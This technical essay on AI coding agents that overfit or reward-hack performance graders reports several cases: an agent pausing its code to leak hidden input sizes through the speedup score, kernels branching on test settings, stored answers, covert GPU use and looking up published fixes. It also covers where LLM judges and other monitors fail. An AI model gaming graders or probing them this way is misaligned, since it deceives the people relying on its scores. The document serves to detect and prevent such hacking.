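1. A secret number, the score seed, generates the sizes and contents of the inputs whenever the agent asks for a score. The contents alternate among three statistical distributions.
2. The grader returns only a speedup and never the program's output.
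3. During timing, the grader switches between several inputs, so a program that simply repeats its last answer fails the correctness check.
4. A different secret seed generates the inputs for the final grade.

One agent tried to learn the size of the hidden inputs by submitting code that paused for a time computed from that size, so that the reported speedup would reveal it. The agent gained nothing from this because the final grade used the other seed, and its final program was about as fast as the baseline.

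Secret seeds do not help if every input from the generator shares a pattern that programs can exploit. The twelve programs that searched the most likely part of a list first would have passed with any seed. Someone therefore has to consider what the test data have in common.

New inputs also need a suitable tolerance for rounding errors. A faster program may add numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result, so the grader allows larger errors for longer sums. Budanaz and colleagues adapted 494 tasks from existing benchmarks and repaired the inputs of 201. For some of the original inputs, no tolerance could separate harmless rounding from wrong answers.

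### Repeated timing with a significance test

The same grader uses the Mann–Whitney test to decide whether a difference in speed is real. The test ranks the timings of both programs together and calculates the probability that chance alone would separate them as clearly. If each program runs five times and every new timing beats every old one, that probability is $1/\binom{10}{5} = 1/252$, or about 0.4%. The grader accepts a difference if the probability is below 10%. Otherwise it records a speedup of exactly 1 for that input.

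A 10% threshold is lenient. If two programs are equally fast, the grader will record a speedup for the new one about one time in ten on any given input. A loop that tries 100 useless changes would produce about ten apparent improvements, most of them small. The engineer should therefore time the final program again and ignore the timings that led the loop to select it.

This method requires only machine time and corrects for luck in the timings, but it cannot detect a gain that depends on the test inputs, a favorable memory layout or a particular chip.

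### Searching the code

The check that takes the least effort is a text search for code that compares an input with a known test setting. Gallego reports that this search finds every winning kernel with an explicit branch for particular settings, before anyone runs a held-out test. Hardware limits caused two of the 16 failures. Of the other 14, at least seven had such a branch, according to the published descriptions.

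At least four of the 14 had no such branch. They include the multiplication kernel that overflowed the registers, which had the second-worst held-out speed in the study. A text search also can't detect a wrong constant, such as the one in Gemini's lookup proof that was too large by 5.

Branches can be harmless too. Opus wrote separate code for each of the three widths that a hash function's description allowed, tuned all three equally, and kept a small gain on the held-out width. A search for branches therefore gives the engineer a list of places to test.

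Some overfitting leaves a more distinctive trace, such as the six-digit verse numbers in Codex's first programs. The HPCAgent-Bench scan looks for suspicious operations, such as pausing, reading a timer, opening files or loading other code during a run. The scan and a check for speeds that the hardware could not reach flagged 54 of 10,633 graded programs (about 0.5%), few enough for people to inspect. A separate check on which chip the code used caught two programs that secretly ran their calculations on the GPU in a test meant for the CPU.

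### Reading the agent's log

An agent's log can show why it made a change, which the code alone may not. Cui and colleagues used logs to establish that an agent had studied the validator and shaped its program to fit it. They also wrote a checklist for an independent reviewer that covers altered tests, stored answers, reduced workloads, and dependence on temporary files or other hidden state.

But as the multiplication kernel showed, a log that doesn't mention a dependence on the test environment is weak evidence that the program is sound, because an agent can't report a dependence it hasn't noticed.

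Logs that list the errors an agent declined to fix can also point to faults in the harness. Askarbekuly and colleagues discovered this by accident when both Claude and Codex refused to fit one training recording because its label looked wrong. The researchers reviewed the label and corrected it.

Logs can also mislead auditors about how much an agent's score depends on looking up answers. Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, had its auditor read logs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the agent had looked up the published fix instead of working it out. But when Cursor sealed the software's version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could probably have solved many of those tasks without the published fix.

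The score fell by 14 points, compared with the roughly 55 it would have lost if every success that involved a lookup had depended on it. Opus may have been able to solve most of those tasks anyway, or it may have found the answers another way. The log audit showed what the agent did, and the second run gave a better idea of how much the score depended on it.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of programs by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. Gabor and colleagues compared a language model judge, hidden tests, and a check for edited test files on EvilGenie, their benchmark of 154 difficult programming contest problems. Codex and Claude Code submitted 308 programs, and human reviewers classified 12 of them as reward hacking. GPT-5 judged each program from its code and the problem statement. It missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged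 three others. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test, which GPT-5 could not see.

The hidden tests were less reliable. Across three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were hacks, three used shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts with a mistake or a slow algorithm. Three other shortcuts passed every hidden test because the tests covered too little. The file check flagged only correct programs, all by Gemini's agent.

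These results favor judges, but the programs were short and the hacks mostly obvious. Human reviewers also focused on 27 cases that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have missed a hack that escaped every detector. Hidden tests, however, usually cost less than a judge, and persuasive text inside a program cannot change their results.

Shetty and Jain (2025) gave their judge more information. In the GSO benchmark, an agent succeeds if its patch to real software is correct and achieves at least 95% of the speedup of an expert's patch. The judge, again GPT-5, receives both patches, the tests and a written definition of a hack. It assesses each patch several times independently, and the majority decides the final verdict.

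On average, the judge flagged 30% of a model's attempts. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only about two-fifths of the flagged patches. Some patches stored results between calls, some fitted the test data, and some removed features to save time. Shetty and Jain tuned the judge by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not hacks the judge missed. The GSO leaderboard now also gives each model a score with the detected hacks removed.

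Longer logs are harder to judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a collection of 517 coding sessions. Claude generated the sessions, about half of them with a planted hack, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once.

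These percentages are macro F1 scores, which combine missed hacks and false alarms and average the results for hacked and harmless sessions. Deshpande and colleagues incorrectly describe 63% as the share of hacks that the judge found. A judge that called every session in the collection harmless would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result.

The judges tended to miss a hack and call the session harmless if the user approved the result or the agent openly described its shortcut. They also mistook some hacks for ordinary bad engineering. They were better at detecting mechanical tricks, such as altered tests, than hacks that could be recognized only by understanding the user's purpose.

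More recent judges are better, but they still have difficulty with long logs. *RH-Detect* (October 2026) is a benchmark that combines several collections of hacks. Two general-purpose models exceed 93% accuracy on it, but the four strongest judges are 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and another collection with long logs. A strong judge can remain as accurate when given only selected excerpts, but not if a weaker model chooses them. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) also finds that a more capable judge is better at telling reward hacking from honest failure.

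| Test | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Problem and finished program | 2 of 12 hacks missed, 3 false alarms |
| TRACE | One long session at a time | F1 score of 45% |
| *RH-Detect* | Mixed collections | Over 93% accuracy for two models, lower on long logs |
| *BenchShield* | Task, log and outcome | 36.4% accuracy |

The worst result comes from *BenchShield* (2026), in which a judge missed 65% of hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of honest ones, which is worse than guessing. The judge had no access to the grader's code or records. The log shows what the agent tried, but the grader's code and records may be needed to establish whether the attempt affected the score. It is therefore sensible that the GSO judge had access to the tests and an expert's solution, although the two studies used different programs, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of that access.

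Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 2% of programs contain a hack, and a judge correctly classifies 93% of both hacked and honest programs. Out of 10,000 programs, it would flag 186 of the 200 hacked ones and 686 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct, so someone would have to check them. Checking would be easier if the judge pointed to the suspicious step. HackBench, a test described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), requires a judge to identify the exact commands that carry out a hack in a full optimization log.

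Most of these judges look for cheating, which is only part of environment-specific overfitting. A judge can recognize a stored answer, but it would have to work out how many registers were in use to predict the slowdown in the multiplication kernel. Gallego's AI auditors had an easier task because they were given each kernel's held-out result and only had to explain it.

### Changing the search

Some changes to the loop make overfitting less likely. For example, error reports can include the failed input and the program's output but omit the correct answer. When Askarbekuly and colleagues did this, Codex stopped memorizing answers, but they made three other changes at the same time.

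Withholding scores altogether can lead agents to write slower programs. Budanaz and colleagues compared agents that could request scores freely with "blind" agents that received none and could submit only once. On the tasks that both solved, the blind agents' programs ran at 0.88 times the speed of the other agents' programs. They were also slower than the programs of agents that could request scores but submit only once, so the missing scores are the likely cause. The blind agents used about 41% fewer tokens.

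A harness can usually keep its inputs secret and still return the measured speedup to the agent. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that learned only whether each attempt was an improvement did as well as agents that saw full scores. However, those agents trained machine-learning models, and an agent optimizing a kernel may need to know which input sizes are slow.

Isolation blocks other ways for an agent to get the answers. Starting each search from a fresh copy of the project, as in the second Quran study, keeps the agent from reading earlier work there. The agent may still have access to earlier work through its own memory feature, so Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend checking that feature after each run. Isolation takes some setup and can make honest work harder. For example, Cursor's restrictions also cut off the internet, which an engineer might legitimately use to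 read documentation.

A loop can also score every candidate in several environments and use the lowest score, as Thompson and Layzell did with four chips. Each environment adds evaluation work, so testing on four chips at the original pace takes four GPUs, and none of them can then serve as a held-out test. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to SpecBench and found that more varied tests don't always help.

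Written prohibitions are the easiest change to make, and the evidence for them is mixed. Opus's sumcheck kernel used no fixed values after they were banned, but it still favored the tested case. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, adding a rule about validation lowered the average rate of reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Cui and colleagues obtained valid results in six of seven reruns with stricter rules, but there were no reruns under the old rules, so it is unclear how much the wording helped. Rules can do little about a dependence that the agent hasn't noticed, though they can discourage it from taking shortcuts it recognizes as forbidden.

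### Two sets of design rules combined

Gallego drew six rules from the kernel searches, and Askarbekuly and colleagues drew five from the Quran study. The two sets overlap, so together they make ten rules.

| Rule | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score the final program on data the search never used | Askarbekuly and colleagues | Two studies, with four changes between them |
| Keep held-out settings out of the task description | Gallego | Paired experiment that changed only this |
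| Choose held-out settings that a model cannot guess | Gallego | A theorem and a few kernels |
| Measure held-out speed as well as correctness | Gallego | 14 of 16 failures gave correct output |
| Do not rely on written prohibitions | Gallego | One kernel |
| Use code searches only as a first filter | Gallego | Two kernels that a search would miss |
| Keep correct answers out of error reports | Askarbekuly and colleagues | Same two studies, four changes at once |
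| Run each search in a separate, clean copy | Askarbekuly and colleagues | One search that read another's work |
| Check the agent's memory and settings after each run | Askarbekuly and colleagues | Two incidents, neither of which affected a result |
| Report separate scores, the cause of each failure, and predictions made in advance | Both | One costly error in the Quran scores, and Gallego's audit of 16 failures |

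Only the rule about task descriptions is based on an experiment that changed a single factor. That experiment clearly showed that models copy disclosed settings, but it did not clearly show that hiding the settings improves transfer. The rules based on one or two incidents may still be worth following, because most take little effort and one incident is enough to prove that a leak is possible.

### Finding the cause of a lost gain

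If an engineer moves a program to a new machine with new data and the gain vanishes, either change could be responsible. Changing one property at a time separates their effects. Suppose a company wants a faster program for removing duplicate records from customer lists. The test harness runs on one server with lists of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 records. Three searches each produce a program that is supposedly 1.40 times as fast as the original.

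The engineer first times each program again under the original conditions. The next three tests each change one property and leave the others as they were in the search, and the last test changes them all. Every test also times the original program, and the results are accurate to about 0.02.

| Test | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the search | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
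| New timings only | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| New records, same sizes | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| New sizes, such as 270,000 records | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| Another type of server | 1.29 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| All changes together | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Decision | Accept | Limit to the first server type | Reject |

All three programs lose a little of their gain with new timings. Nothing else changed, so the lost part came from lucky timings, and the second row is a better baseline for the later results than 1.40. New records make no measurable difference, which rules out stored answers.

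Program A keeps most of its gain in every test. The company can accept it, but should expect a speedup of about 1.3.

Program B is fast at every size but slower than the original on the other server. Program A is 1.29 times as fast as the original on that server, so improvement there is possible. The engineer finds that program B uses a large table that fits only in the first server's cache. If the company keeps its first servers, program B is a sound specialization, and the engineer can install it on them and keep the original elsewhere.

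Program C has special code for the three tested sizes and a slow method for all others. Customers' lists come in every size, so the engineer rejects the program. A repaired version could use the special code for those three sizes and the original program for the rest. Before accepting that version, the engineer should test it on sizes not used in the first decision.
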